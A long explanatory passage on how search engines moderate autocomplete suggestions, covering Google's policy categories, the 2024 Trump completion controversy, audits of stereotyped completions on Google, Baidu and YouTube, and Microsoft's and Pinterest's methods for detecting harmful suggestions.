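In April 2018, Google widened its ban on hateful completions, which had covered a list of characteristics such as race, religion and gender. The new version covered anything that people could reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced towards any person or group. The old list did not include beliefs such as feminism, so it left out completions like "feminists are sexist", which The Outline mentioned in its report on the change. Google also barred completions that glorify or trivialise violence or disparage its victims. A song title that would otherwise break the rules could still appear if the completion included a word like "lyrics".

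Google's current rules are on two help pages. The autocomplete page lists the categories, and the general policy page defines most of them and gives the dates of their latest revisions. Seven categories apply to many search features, and the last four in the table apply only to autocomplete.

| Category | What the rule bars | Earliest dated mention | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Anything that could directly help someone cause serious and immediate harm, including self-harm | April 2018 | September 2022 |
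| Harassing content | Threats, bullying, unwanted sexualisation, mockery of victims, denial of an atrocity | June 2021 | October 2022 |
| Hateful content | Promoting violence or discrimination against a group, or disparaging it | April 2018 | March 2023 |
| Sexually explicit content | Nudity and graphic sex, but not medical or sex-education terms | April 2018 | March 2023 |
| Terrorist content | Material that groups using violence against civilians produce, or that promotes them | June 2021 | September 2023 |
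| Violence and gore | Shocking or gratuitous violence, including animal abuse | April 2018 | February 2024 |
| Vulgar language | Profanity meant mainly to shock | June 2021 | May 2023 |
| Elections | Positions for or against a politician or party, and claims about voting or the integrity of an election | September 2020 | February 2024 |
| Health | Medical claims that could be hazardous | Not known | February 2024 |
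| Named people | Disparaging or sensitive terms, harassment, exposure of private information | June 2016 | February 2024 |
| Serious malevolent acts | Accusations of grave wrongdoing that lack well-established or expert evidence | Not known | February 2024 |

The June 2021 dates come from Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google Search Content Policies In One Place* (2021), which reported that Google had gathered its search policies on a single page. Some of those rules may be older.

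Google's rule on names goes further than the German and South Australian courts, which expected action only after a complaint. Google now tries to block disparaging completions about named people before anyone sees them, even when they are accurate. Its rule on malevolent acts allows accusations supported by good evidence, but the stricter rule on names could still block those about a named person.

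The election rule also applies regardless of accuracy. Google said in *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News*, published two months before the 2020 US election, that it would remove both "you can vote by phone" and "you can't vote by phone". One of those statements is true in any given place, and a voter might find it useful. But removing both means Google doesn't have to check the voting law in each place, and a completion is a poor way to learn about voting rules anyway. Google also ruled out "donate to" followed by any party's or candidate's name.

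Google's systems also try to withhold completions that are harmless in themselves but lead to violent or hateful content. They do the same for those unlikely to return much reliable information, such as rumours after a news event. These rules would cover "did the holocaust happen", given the results it returned in December 2016. Google makes exceptions for art, education, history and science, and for completions that help people follow current events.

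A user can report a completion on a phone by holding a finger on it and tapping "Report this". Google says it reviews these reports but "might not remove the prediction", and it offers a separate form for legal complaints. Raicu thought the tool suited plainly offensive completions but not ones like "are women equal to men", where the problem was how Google interpreted the question. Anyone can still run a suppressed query of any category by typing it in full.

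### The missing completion about Trump

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, people noticed that Google did not suggest Trump's name to users who typed "assassination attempt on". MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that accuses technology companies of bias, reported in *'assassination attempt on trump'* that the suggestions included Truman, Reagan, Gerald Ford, George Wallace and Lenin. VERIFY (2024) tested similar phrases on 29 July. Trump's name did not appear even when the testers typed nearly the whole phrase, though the full search returned plenty of results.

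Less than 100 days before the US presidential election, Donald Trump Jr. accused Google of "intentional election interference" to help Kamala Harris (Fortune, 2024). Others shared screenshots in which typing "president donald" brought up only "president donald duck" and "president donald regan". AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) reported that posts by prominent people, including Trump and members of Congress, drew more than a million likes and shares. In a letter to Google, Senator Roger Marshall asked why it would complete a search phrase with Truman but not Trump (Marshall, 2024).

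Google said nobody there had removed any completions by hand. Its systems blocked completions about hypothetical political violence against current figures, according to a company letter quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2024). Before 13 July, a completion about killing Trump was the kind the filter was meant to block. After the shooting, the out-of-date filter still treated the event as hypothetical. PolitiFact's *Are Google, Meta AI hiding Trump information* quotes Google's separate explanation for "president donald", a bug that "spanned the political spectrum".

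Google began rolling out changes on 29 July. By the next day, "president donald" brought up Donald Trump, and "attempted assassination of" included Trump's name, but the name disappeared if the user added "tr". Google told AP that it had improved the whole system rather than correcting these queries individually, so other topics would change too.

The explanation fits the evidence fairly well. The other names on the list belonged to historical figures, whom a filter for current figures would let through. The clumsy repair also fits a change to a large automated system, since an employee adding one phrase by hand would probably not have let it disappear when a user typed two more letters. Michael Ekstrand, who studies information systems at Drexel University, told AP he had no reason to doubt Google's account. But he and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University also said that outsiders would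 find it extremely hard to prove bias either way. Trying the names of other living politicians who had recently survived an attack would have been a useful test.

Even by Google's own account, this was a serious failure. MRC Free Speech America objected that no rational person considered the shooting hypothetical, and Google conceded that its systems were out of date. In 2020 the company had said that it could detect breaking news within a few minutes. So it seems likely that some part of Google Search detected the shooting almost at once while the filter for political violence remained unchanged for two weeks. Google's written exception for current events would have allowed the completion.

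### Why a gap can look like steering

Trump's absence attracted attention because Google did suggest other names, including Truman and Lenin, after "assassination attempt on". If it had offered no completions for the phrase, few people would have drawn a conclusion about Trump. A partial list can make users wonder who left him out, just as Raicu wondered why Google completed questions about Zoroastrians but not Christians.

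Users have no way to find out why a completion is missing. Google says a YouTube completion may be missing because the search is unpopular or too new, because it insults a named person or breaks another rule, or because other users reported it. These cases all look the same on the screen. Google says it displays a notice where possible when it removes web results, but its help pages on completions contain no mention of such a notice. A short notice that some completions had been withheld would have let Trump's supporters know that Google was filtering them, though it would not have satisfied those supporters.

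A filter that Google applies consistently to everyone can still favour one candidate. In July 2024, a ban on completions about attacks on current politicians mattered far more for the candidate who had just been shot at. The rule on names can have a similar effect. If many people search for a scandal about one candidate and few search for anything bad about the other, hiding all disparaging completions mainly helps the first. Showing that nobody intended to favour a candidate therefore does not settle whether the list of completions did so. Researchers have run experiments on whether such one-sided suppression changes what people choose.

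## Audits of what completions say about social groups and politicians

The published screenshots of Google's completions for "are jews" and "assassination attempt on" each captured a few lists at one moment, so they can't show whether Google treats other religions or politicians the same way. An audit checks this by running the same test for many groups or people and comparing the results. The idea comes from studies of hiring discrimination. As Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) explain in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, researchers in those studies varied an applicant's race and looked at whether the chance of a callback changed.

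### How an audit works

The researcher picks a prefix with a gap, such as "why are X so", and a list of groups to fill it. A program enters each version and saves the completions. People or another program then label the completions, for example as negative, neutral or positive, and the researcher compares the labels across groups.

The comparison matters because some prefixes attract complaints about almost anything. In a May 2019 example included with *suggests*, a free program for auditing autocomplete, seven of Google's ten completions for "geese are" were complaints: "evil", "mean", "aggressive", "jerks", "the worst", "scary" and "annoying". Seven rude completions about one nationality would therefore mean little without counts for other nationalities.

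Completions also depend on who is searching and where, so researchers try to remove those differences. In *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) opened a new private browser window for every prefix and did not log in. They made their searches appear to come from five US states and repeated them three times, a few days apart. Location made little difference, with 87% to 97% of completions matching between New Jersey and each of the other four states.

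Using a clean browser makes it fair to compare completions, but real users may see different ones. In early 2017, Robertson and colleagues paid 187 people to install a browser extension that collected Google's completions for 21 political searches. "2017 US President" produced the same four completions for everyone, while "China" produced 69 different ones across the group. The participants joined over about five weeks, so changes in the news probably explain some of the variety. Still, one clean browser on one day would have captured only a small part of the completions Google showed for "China".

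### A small group-swap test

In a group-swap test, researchers change only the name of the group in a query. Suppose a researcher types "why are X so" with three different groups in place of X and gets the following results.

| Group (invented figures) | Completions returned | Completions that fit the prefix and name the group | Negative completions | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| northerners | 10 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
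| southerners | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| islanders | 0 | 0 | 0 | none to count |

Southerners have the highest share of insulting completions, but someone who types the prefix about northerners sees twice as many insults. The southerners' share is based on only three completions, so changing one label would move it to 33% or 100%.

Islanders seem to get the fewest negative completions, but the search engine may have suppressed completions about them, or too few people may have searched for them. The researcher could check by typing "islanders" alone. If that produces a full list about ferries and hotels, the search engine has plenty of data on islanders, and suppression becomes more likely. Trying a second wording and another name for the group would also help.

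Audits can also start with a search term that names no social group and check whether the completions add one. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) typed the names of children's products into the shopping sites Amazon and Target and counted how often the completions added a gender, as in "cars for boys".

### Stereotypes on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo

Most of these audits build on work by two linguists, Baker and Potts (2013). For *Why do white people have thin lips?*, they typed question words and the names of social groups into Google and sorted the 2,690 questions it suggested by the quality they mentioned. Questions about Muslims and Jews often concerned their appearance or behaviour, and questions about white people concerned their sexual attitudes. Baker reports in *In the press*, a post from the Lancaster University research centre CASS, that men, black people and gay people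 drew the most negative stereotypes of the 12 groups. Ha and colleagues cite the same study but list Muslim, Jewish, gay and black people instead.

Newspapers reported on the study in May 2013, in the week of the German ruling on R.S., as Potts noted in CASS's *Beyond 'auto-complete search forms'* (2013). Baker and Potts wanted users to be able to flag offensive completions, which Google allowed four years later. They thought it was obvious that the questions were "the sorts of questions that other people have typed into Google", in a passage quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*. Ha and colleagues are less sure, citing later work by Graham suggesting that search volume matters less than people assume. An audit therefore measures what a search engine displays and is only a rough guide to what the public thinks.

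In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) introduced the "why are X so" prefix that several later studies copied. They tried 382 groups on Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected about 2,000 stereotypes, which covered 274 of the groups. None of the three search engines produced a stereotype about LGBTQ+ people.

Leidinger and Rogers (2023) used the same prefix on the same search engines to find out which stereotypes the companies suppress. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* reports heavy suppression for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnic groups, and lighter suppression for age and gender, where derogatory completions appeared. Google and DuckDuckGo suppressed a great deal, and Yahoo much less. In examples from the researchers' later talk, *How moderated are LLMs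 compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023), Yahoo completed "why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich", while the stricter search engines still offered "sensitive" and "controlling" for women, and "shallow" and "self-absorbed" for men.

Google's written ban on hateful completions covers gender as well as religion, so the rule doesn't explain this difference. Perhaps Google doesn't regard "why are men so shallow" as disparaging enough to remove. Or its filters may be strongest where the press has embarrassed it most, although the same 2016 story included both "are women evil" and "are jews evil". Ha and colleagues quote Rogers criticising search companies for relying on "quiet patches" to completions that journalists or researchers have made notorious.

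### Google and Baidu

In November 2023, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) ran the test on Google in English and on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, in Chinese. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* covers 146 groups. The team dropped groups with no direct Chinese equivalent, such as "frat boys", and had bilingual students check the translations.

Google offered no completions for any of the seven sexual-orientation groups. It offered them for about half of the 47 nationalities and about a third of the 30 ethnic groups. Baidu offered completions for every nationality and for five of the seven sexual-orientation groups, but its completions about sexual orientation all changed the question. For example, it turned "why are bisexual people so" into "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?"

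The team found that 53% of Google's 734 completions and 41% of Baidu's 1,659 changed the question or the group. They excluded these and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the rest. More than half of the rest were labeled negative in nearly every category on both search engines, and Baidu's negative share was higher in most. These shares leave out the excluded completions, so they do not mean that more than half of everything Google displayed was negative.

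In the Chinese half of the study, the completions also depended heavily on the exact wording of the prefix. The team used a formal and a conversational translation of "why are X so". Each produced nearly 1,180 completions, but only 579 appeared under both. An auditor who used only one translation would have missed about half of the completions the other produced.

### Race on YouTube

Ha, Kong and Jhaver collected their YouTube completions in July and August 2023. For each of four racial groups, they combined 12 terms, such as "black man" and "black women", with seven sentence openings built on verbs like "is", "can" and "should", which made 84 prefixes per group. They removed unrelated completions, such as those about the colour white, and then duplicates, which left 241. They sorted 217 of these by subject.

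| Group | Prefixes with at least one relevant completion (of 84) | Different completions | Completions sorted by subject | About hygiene, lack of money, aggression or misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36 | 99 | 98 | 0 |
| Black | 35 | 95 | 87 | 23 |
| Asian | 17 | 37 | 28 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Equal numbers of prefixes about White and Black people produced almost equal numbers of completions, but only the completions about Black people mentioned hygiene or a lack of money. Nine of the 11 completions about aggression were also about Black people, including "run like a black man is chasing you". This contrast is stronger evidence than a list of offensive completions would be, because the similar numbers allow a direct comparison between the two groups.

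The researchers also watched about ten videos for each completion. These sometimes changed the completion's meaning, but a user who doesn't open them sees only the words in the list. "Black woman can't buy a dress" reads like a joke about poverty, but the top video shows shop staff treating a Black customer worse than a white one. The researchers included "How often should a black man wash his hair" in the hygiene total, though they accept that it may come from Black viewers looking for advice on textured hair.

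YouTube's completions included "do white lives matter" but nothing similar about Black Lives Matter. The authors describe this as the removal of the movement from the list, which goes further than their data. YouTube may have suppressed completions about the movement, but people looking for it may instead type "black lives matter" or "BLM", which the study's prefixes would not have caught.

### What an empty list means

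Researchers usually have to guess why a list of completions is empty. Liu and colleagues went through the empty lists by hand and thought most of Baidu's were for groups unfamiliar in China, such as boomers and hipsters. Google's included lists for homeless people and Black Americans, and the researchers thought Google had suppressed those completions on purpose. Both explanations are sensible, but they depend on the researchers' judgement about what people search for.

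On YouTube, 77 of the 84 prefixes about Hispanic people produced no relevant completions. Ha and colleagues conclude that YouTube under-represents minorities, but they note that people may say "Latino" or "Mexican" instead. A second run with those words could have tested whether the choice of term explained the result.

The best evidence of deliberate suppression comes from comparing studies over time. Around 2013, Baker and Potts found that gay people were among the groups with the most negative completions on Google. In 2021 and again in 2023, researchers found no negative completions about them. People can't have stopped asking those questions altogether, so Google almost certainly blocked the completions. Missing completions for popular searches can also suggest suppression. Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing* describes an early audit that collected completions for hundreds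 of queries about sex and violence to find out what each company censored. Many people search for sex, so an empty list of completions for those queries is unlikely to reflect a lack of data.

Rewritten completions are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Baidu deliberately steered users away from "why are bisexual people so" or whether its users just ask other questions about bisexuality.

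### Who decides what counts as a stereotype

Labels can shift the results as much as the choice of prefix. GPT-4 labelled a completion asking why poor people are so tired as negative. The question's mood is negative, but it doesn't insult poor people, and someone might ask it out of sympathy. A label for negative mood would also miss "are asians smarter", which Ha and colleagues count as a stereotype because it supports the image of Asian Americans as a "model minority". Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have mislabelled some of the Chinese text.

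Human labellers disagree too. Suppose two people each label the same 100 completions. Both call 20 of them harmful, the first person alone flags another 20, the second alone flags another 10, and both accept the remaining 50. They agree on 70, which sounds good. But if one person flagged 40% at random and the other 30%, they would still agree on about 54. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

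κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this invented case, the auditor could report that 20% of the completions were harmful if both people had to label them harmful, or 50% if one was enough. Two of the YouTube researchers coded their completions together and settled differences by discussion, which gives one list of labels but doesn't show how often they first disagreed.

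Search users have their own views on what is inappropriate. Participants in a study by Jhaver, described in Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026), often asked for personal controls such as word filters and blocking. These controls would let people who disagree about a completion each decide whether to see it, but they wouldn't help the group that the completion insults.

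### Feeding completions back in

A list of up to ten completions is a small sample of those a search engine can offer. *Auditing autocomplete* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced recursive interrogation, which the *suggests* program carries out. The program enters a first query, such as "abortion", and saves the completions. It then enters each completion as a new query, saves the results, and repeats the process to a chosen depth.

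In the example published with the program, "abortion" led to "abortion statistics", among other completions. Later steps reached "statistics on abortion in nigeria" and questions about the cast of *Unplanned*, an anti-abortion film. The program records each query, the completion it led to and that completion's place in the list. These links form a network that shows which topics can be reached by many routes. The crawl took about 14 minutes, including pauses of about one second between requests to keep the search engine from blocking it.

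This method finds completions that a single list would miss, but it also reaches unrelated topics. Queries that start with abortion law can lead to the cast of a film, which a user interested in the law might never look up, so the researcher has to decide which branches are still relevant.

### Completions about German politicians

Researchers in Cologne have used both simple and recursive audits to test whether search completions differ for male and female politicians. The first audit, by Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues (2019), tracked completions for the names of members of the German parliament on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for four months. The only difference it found between the sexes was that men had slightly fewer completions on personal and miscellaneous topics. Some completions appeared most of the time, while others appeared only intermittently.

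That audit counted a completion that appeared once as much as one that appeared every day, and it ignored position in the list. Haak and Schaer addressed both problems in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, which first appeared in 2021. They collected completions twice a day for 34 months and grouped them into personal topics, places, and politics and economics. For each politician and topic, they calculated an exposure score:

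score = Σ (2^P(i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1), where the sum runs over positions i = 1 to 10.

P(i) is the share of completions at position i that concern the topic. If half of the completions in first place are political, that adds 0.41 to the score. The same share adds 0.21 in third place and 0.12 in tenth, because people pay less attention to the bottom of a list. The highest possible score is about 4.5.

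Male politicians averaged 0.70 for political completions and female politicians 0.49. Political completions also appeared about one place lower for women. This suggests that people who looked up a female politician saw less about her work. But the personal details in the model, including gender, age and party, together explained only about 5% of the variation in this score.

The recursive audit reached the opposite result. For *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2022), Haak and Schaer entered the names of 55 leading politicians into Google over two days in February 2022. They entered each name alone and then with each letter from a to z after it, which gave up to 270 completions per name in the first round. They then entered the completions as new queries, to a depth of eight, and collected 21,407 suggestions. They cut branches that were no longer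 about the politician. For example, "volker wissing", the name of a minister, led to "wissing", which is also a town. They dropped the former minister Gerd Müller because most completions for his name were about the footballer.

This time, women had a larger share of political completions than men. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers had also tested age, party and political office against several topics. With that many tests, one or two are likely to reach significance by chance. The gender comparison also did not account for office. Current ministers had more political completions, so if the women in the sample were more often ministers than the men, that alone could produce the gap.

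Haak and Schaer suggest that bias in the first ten completions may differ from bias in the rarer ones further down. They also mention that the recursive audit included phrases, while the earlier ones used single words. The choice of politicians may matter too, since the earlier study covered more than a thousand politicians and the later one mostly ministers and party leaders. The earlier study is the better guide to what people see when they type a name and glance at the list. Haak and Schaer posted the recursive study online again in January 2026, but its data are from 2022.

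Both studies treat any difference between the completions for men and women as bias. That standard is debatable, because the public may ask different questions about men and women, and a search engine that reported those questions accurately would count as biased. The difference may still be worth correcting, since the completions could perpetuate it. The studies also can't show whether Google favours a party, because they sorted completions by topic, and a politician's political completions could all be flattering or all hostile.

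### From prefixes to people

An audit covers only the prefixes the researcher chose, and total exposure also depends on how often people type each one:

exposures = Σ n(p) × s(p), where the sum runs over all prefixes p.

Here n(p) is the number of times people type prefix p, and s(p) is the share of those times that the harmful completion appears. An audit estimates s(p), but only the company knows n(p). Suppose one prefix always brings up an insult and people type it 100 times a month, while another brings up an insult 1% of the time and people type it a million times a month. The first looks far worse in an audit, but it causes 100 exposures a month while the second causes 10,000.

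Baker and Potts thought young or uncritical users might automatically absorb the stereotypes they read in completions, but did not argue that people in general do. In *Age and Gender Stereotypes Reflected in Google's Autocomplete Function* (2020), Roy and Ayalon audited Google's completions about older people and wrote that such completions "may lead to the spread of harmful stereotypes". The concern is reasonable, but an audit can't measure uptake or effect.

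The results also go out of date. *Searching for Representation* (2021) cites Robertson's finding that Google's completions change frequently. The Google, Baidu and YouTube lists described here are from 2023 or earlier, so the same prefixes may produce different completions in December 2026.

### Audits of AI systems

Leidinger and Rogers also tried their search-box questions on language models. In the 2023 talk, they reported giving three models unfinished questions such as "why are old women so". GPT-3.5 Turbo refused outright in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the category of group. Falcon often completed the question with an insult and then criticized its own completion. Llama 2 mostly completed the question and offered evidence for the stereotype. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) describes their later, larger test of seven models and more than 170 groups.

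These tests show how a model responds when a user starts a stereotype, so they can't tell us what an assistant would suggest to someone who hadn't. Nobody appears to have published a group-swap audit of the suggested prompts in AI assistants, which would be harder to run because those prompts vary with the conversation.

A researcher could still audit suggested prompts by sending an assistant the message "My new neighbours are Danish" from many fresh accounts and "My new neighbours are Somali" from many others, then labelling the prompts that the assistant suggests next. The researcher would also need to compare two batches of the Danish message with each other. If those two batches differ as much as the Danish and Somali ones do, the difference between Danish and Somali is probably ordinary variation in the model's output.

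## How Microsoft and Pinterest defined and tested for harmful suggestions

Outside auditors can choose their own definition of harm, but a search company has to write one that its staff and filters can apply to millions of suggestions before anyone sees them. In 2020, researchers at Microsoft, which runs Bing, and at the image-sharing site Pinterest published unusually open accounts of how developers do this. Language models have since taken over part of the work, but some recent filters still check only the words of a suggestion and ignore what the user typed, a weakness Microsoft's researchers had already pointed out.

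### What counts as a problematic suggestion

Hazen and colleagues found no standard definition of a harmful suggestion, so they used their own. It covers any suggestion that may be "unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory, or biased", or that may promote deceit, misinformation or other harmful content, including sexual, violent and suicidal material. They sort this content into the following categories.

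| Category | The user types | The completion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech | girls are | not that smart |
| Illicit activities and speech | how to join | ISIS |
| Manipulation, misinformation and controversy | climate change | is not proven |
| Stereotypes and bias | women are bad | managers |
| Adult content | how to find | porn videos |
| Other | what is it like | to lose a child |

Some of their examples come from Bing's search logs, so they show what a filter has to catch and not necessarily what Bing displayed.

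The last row goes beyond Google's published categories. A bereaved parent may want that completion, so a company can't sensibly ban it outright, but it could upset someone who was typing "what is it like to live abroad". The word "unexpectedly" in the definition accounts for this difference between users.

A bad suggestion can target something other than a person or a group. Hazen and colleagues give the examples "bipolar disorder is a fraud" and "should i kill my cat". A filter that detects only insults next to names would miss both.

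Many cases depend on facts or customs that aren't clear from the words alone. A completion that calls someone a serial killer is defamatory unless the person is one, so the system would need a reliable source to check. "Black and tan" is a beer cocktail in the United States, but in Ireland it recalls a brutal British force, and an American labeller might miss the problem. "Girls should play softball" seems harmless but supports the idea that baseball is for boys. Hazen and colleagues recommend having a more varied group of people write the rules and label the examples. That would help with "black and tan", but no choice of labellers will settle whether to remove the softball completion.

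### The same words after different prefixes

Hazen and colleagues give "why do teens commit suicide" as an example of a suggestion that may be problematic because nothing in the prefix, "why do teens", relates to suicide. A worried parent might ask that question, but the suggestion also raises suicide with someone who may have wanted to know why teenagers sleep so late.

For *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) ran a series of crowd experiments using real query logs. They varied the text the user had typed (the prefix), what the user might have been looking for, and the list of completions. This let them separate suggestions that people found problematic on their own from those that people found problematic only after a particular prefix, for both common searches and rarely searched topics.

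In the experiments, people objected to many suggestions only because of the prefix. Olteanu and colleagues warn that ordinary labelling could miss these. If a company gives its labellers a list of whole queries, they will probably accept "why do teens commit suicide" as a reasonable question. A classifier trained on those labels will accept it too, however little the user has typed.

These experiments measured people's judgements rather than harm. Someone asked to assess a list of completions reads it more carefully than someone who glances at it while typing. But a company can act on the findings easily, because it doesn't have to ban the query. It could withhold the completion until the user has typed "why do teens commit". Labellers could then judge only the shortest prefix for which the system would show the completion, instead of all 26 shorter versions of the query.

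### Why random checks miss rare harm

If 1 in 100,000 suggestions is harmful, a team that labels 2,000 random suggestions has about a 98% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the team would have to label about 300,000 random suggestions and find none harmful. Developers therefore have to search where harmful suggestions are more likely.

Rare queries are one such place. Data & Society's *Data Voids* (2018) introduced the term "data voids" for search terms that have little or no good material. Far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", so a search engine has much more material to draw on for basketball. The same shortage affects completions. Hazen and colleagues point out that small groups often make most of the searches for a rare query, and that some of those groups are hostile.

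Derogatory searches about public figures tend to rise after unflattering news. Hazen and colleagues found this pattern in 18 months of Google searches for the congresswoman Maxine Waters and the television host Tucker Carlson, with derogatory searches often overtaking neutral ones. A system that ranks queries by recent counts can keep showing an insult until the days of heavy searching drop out of its records. Hazen and colleagues suggest using a sudden rise as a signal for staff to check the completions for that name.

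People also disguise insults to get past filters. The researchers found "eediot" for "idiot" in Bing's logs, and racial slurs spelled out as harmless-looking words. A human reader understands these spellings at once, but they don't appear in a list of banned words.

### Block lists, templates and user reports

The simplest filter is a block list. A list of single words blocks too much, since banning "scum" also removes "what is pond scum". A list of whole queries is more precise. Staff can add a reported query within moments, and it stays blocked even if a later version of the classifier would allow it. However, the list misses any rewording of that query.

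Templates catch more harmful queries by combining a list of insults with patterns such as "why is X so stupid", where X is any person's name. They work well for short, common queries but poorly for long ones. Machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, catch even more, but Hazen and colleagues report that they also remove more harmless queries. "Prince william trash" looks like an insult to the prince but probably concerns rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia. "Judd apatow sick in the head" names a book by the film director. Checking queries against a database of places and titles would keep both from being removed.

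These filters need a steady supply of new examples. Companies get some from user reports and some from red teams, whose job is to look for failures. They can also look for queries that lead people to click on the same pages as a known bad query, and ask people to label queries that the classifier scores with low confidence. Even then, filtering by wording alone isn't enough. Hazen and colleagues say a search engine should never suggest a query whose results contain malware or pornography.

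When a filter removes the top completion, the next candidate moves up, and it may be another insult that the filter has missed. Some systems therefore use an "N-strike rule". If the filter catches a set number of bad queries near the top of a list, the system shows no completions for that prefix. Such a rule could explain why, in 2020, neither Google nor Bing completed "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are".

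Removing only the insults can make the remaining list look like praise. In one example from the Microsoft paper, the completions for a polarising person began with "is a liar", "is a joke" and "is evil". After filtering, they began with "is back", "is right" and "is awesome". The paper suggests removing the praise as well. This seems right for politicians, since a voter could easily take a list of compliments as a sign that the search engine favours a candidate.

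User reports can also bias the list. If most of a search engine's users support one party, they will report more insults about that party's politicians than about other politicians. Hazen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the classifier after each report so that it suppresses the same wording about anyone.

### How Pinterest turned 20 drug queries into 15,670

Pinterest's filters needed far more examples than its staff could label. Drugs have hundreds of names, people misspell them, and many of the nicknames are ordinary words. Pinterest users made about 13 million harmless searches containing the word "pot" and about 49,000 drug-related ones, so a filter that banned the word would mostly block harmless searches, such as those for cooking pots and flowerpots.

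Mahabal and colleagues built a system called PinSets that uses people's tendency to stay on one topic. Because of this tendency, the surrounding searches show what an ambiguous word like "pot" meant. Someone who searches for "instant pot meal" will probably search for other recipes within a few minutes, while a search for "pot smoke" will probably be followed by other drug terms.

PinSets takes sessions of 5 to 20 queries by one user and links each query to words and word pairs from the other queries in the same session. The strength of the link between a query q and a word or word pair n is

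w(q, n) = log(c² / (|q| × |n|)) + log(c / |q|),

where |q| is the number of sessions containing the query, |n| is the number containing the word or pair, and c is the number in which n appears alongside q. Suppose a query occurs in 1,000 sessions. One word occurs in 100 sessions, 10 of them with the query, and another occurs in 500 sessions, 50 of them with the query. Each word accompanies the query a tenth of the time, but the formula gives the first a score of −11.5 and the second −8.3 (with natural logarithms). The second link is stronger because 50 shared sessions are less likely to be a coincidence.

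The team started with 20 drug queries, such as "cannabis sativa oil" and "meth head". PinSets found 210 words and word pairs with strong links to them, then used these to find 4,711 fairly common queries that were probably about drugs. To reach rarer ones, it went back to the sessions and gave every query a score:

score = (u + 1) / (t + 30).

Here t is the number of sessions containing the query, and u is the number of those sessions in which at least three other queries are on the list of 4,711. The added 1 and 30 hold down the scores of rare queries. A query that appeared in 10 sessions, two of them about drugs, would score 3/40, or 0.075, instead of 0.2. PinSets labels a query as drug-related if it scores at least 0.1 and appears in at least 10 sessions. It labels a query as unrelated if it scores below 0.005 and appears in at least 300 sessions. Any other query, such as "high on life",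 gets neither label.

This produced 15,670 drug queries and about 1.7 million others. Five people rated each query in a sample of 2,000 from each list. A majority agreed that 1,986 of the 2,000 queries from the drug list, or 99.3%, were about drugs. They found none in the other sample. Finding none in 2,000 is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15%, or some 2,600 drug queries among the 1.7 million. The paper also doesn't estimate how many drug queries PinSets missed altogether.

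Pinterest used the lists to train a text classifier, which can label queries that nobody has searched for before. The classifier was weaker than the session data. It missed "durban poison", a strain of marijuana, because neither word suggests a drug. When the two disagree on a common query, Pinterest stores the label from the session data and uses it instead of the classifier's.

The company then repeated the process for its other unsafe categories and found more than a million unsafe queries. After it added them to the training data, human raters found a 90% drop in unsafe suggestions in its routine checks. Mahabal and colleagues don't give the rate before or after, so it's unclear how many unsafe suggestions remained.

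Pinterest also reports that user engagement changed by less than 1%, and takes this as a sign that safe queries weren't harmed. This is weak evidence, because Pinterest could have removed many harmless suggestions without changing engagement if users picked the next one on the list instead.

### What a filter misses and what it removes by mistake

Suppose a search engine shows a billion suggestions a day, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones would still miss 500. If it also mistakenly removed 0.5% of the harmless ones, it would remove about 5 million, or more than 500 for every harmful suggestion it caught, because harmless suggestions are so much more common.

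| Filter (invented daily traffic) | Harmful suggestions shown | Harmless suggestions removed | Harmless removed per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly removes 0.01% | 2,000 | 100,000 | about 13 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly removes 0.5% | 500 | 5 million | about 530 |
| Catches 99.12%, wrongly removes 3% | 88 | 30 million | about 3,000 |

The last row shows the rates for Pinterest's text classifier before the stored corrections. Pinterest measured them against the labels from PinSets, so they don't predict how its whole system would perform on this traffic.

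The 500 missed suggestions harm the people who see them and the people or groups they insult. They are easier to fix if the search engine is showing the same bad completion 500 times, because a single user report can stop it. If they are 500 different completions, a report about one doesn't stop the other 499.

Most of the 5 million mistaken removals made someone type a few extra characters at most, so even a filter this inaccurate may be worth having.

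But these mistakes affect some users more than others. Pinterest's classifier wrongly flagged "nailart nude shape" and "beat up truck", so people interested in nude nail varnish would encounter the filter far more often than people interested in gardening. A filter that treats "gay" as an insult would repeatedly hide ordinary completions from gay users. The most serious mistakes affect people who need help. For the prefix "i feel deep depression", Yuan and colleagues want Apple's system to suggest mental health support and crisis hotlines, but a filter that removed all suggestions would remove those too.

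A company therefore shouldn't use one threshold for all suggestions. It can be strict about accusations against named people and more careful about removing health queries. For a prefix about depression, it would do better to write and check a list of helpful suggestions in advance than to rely on a general filter.

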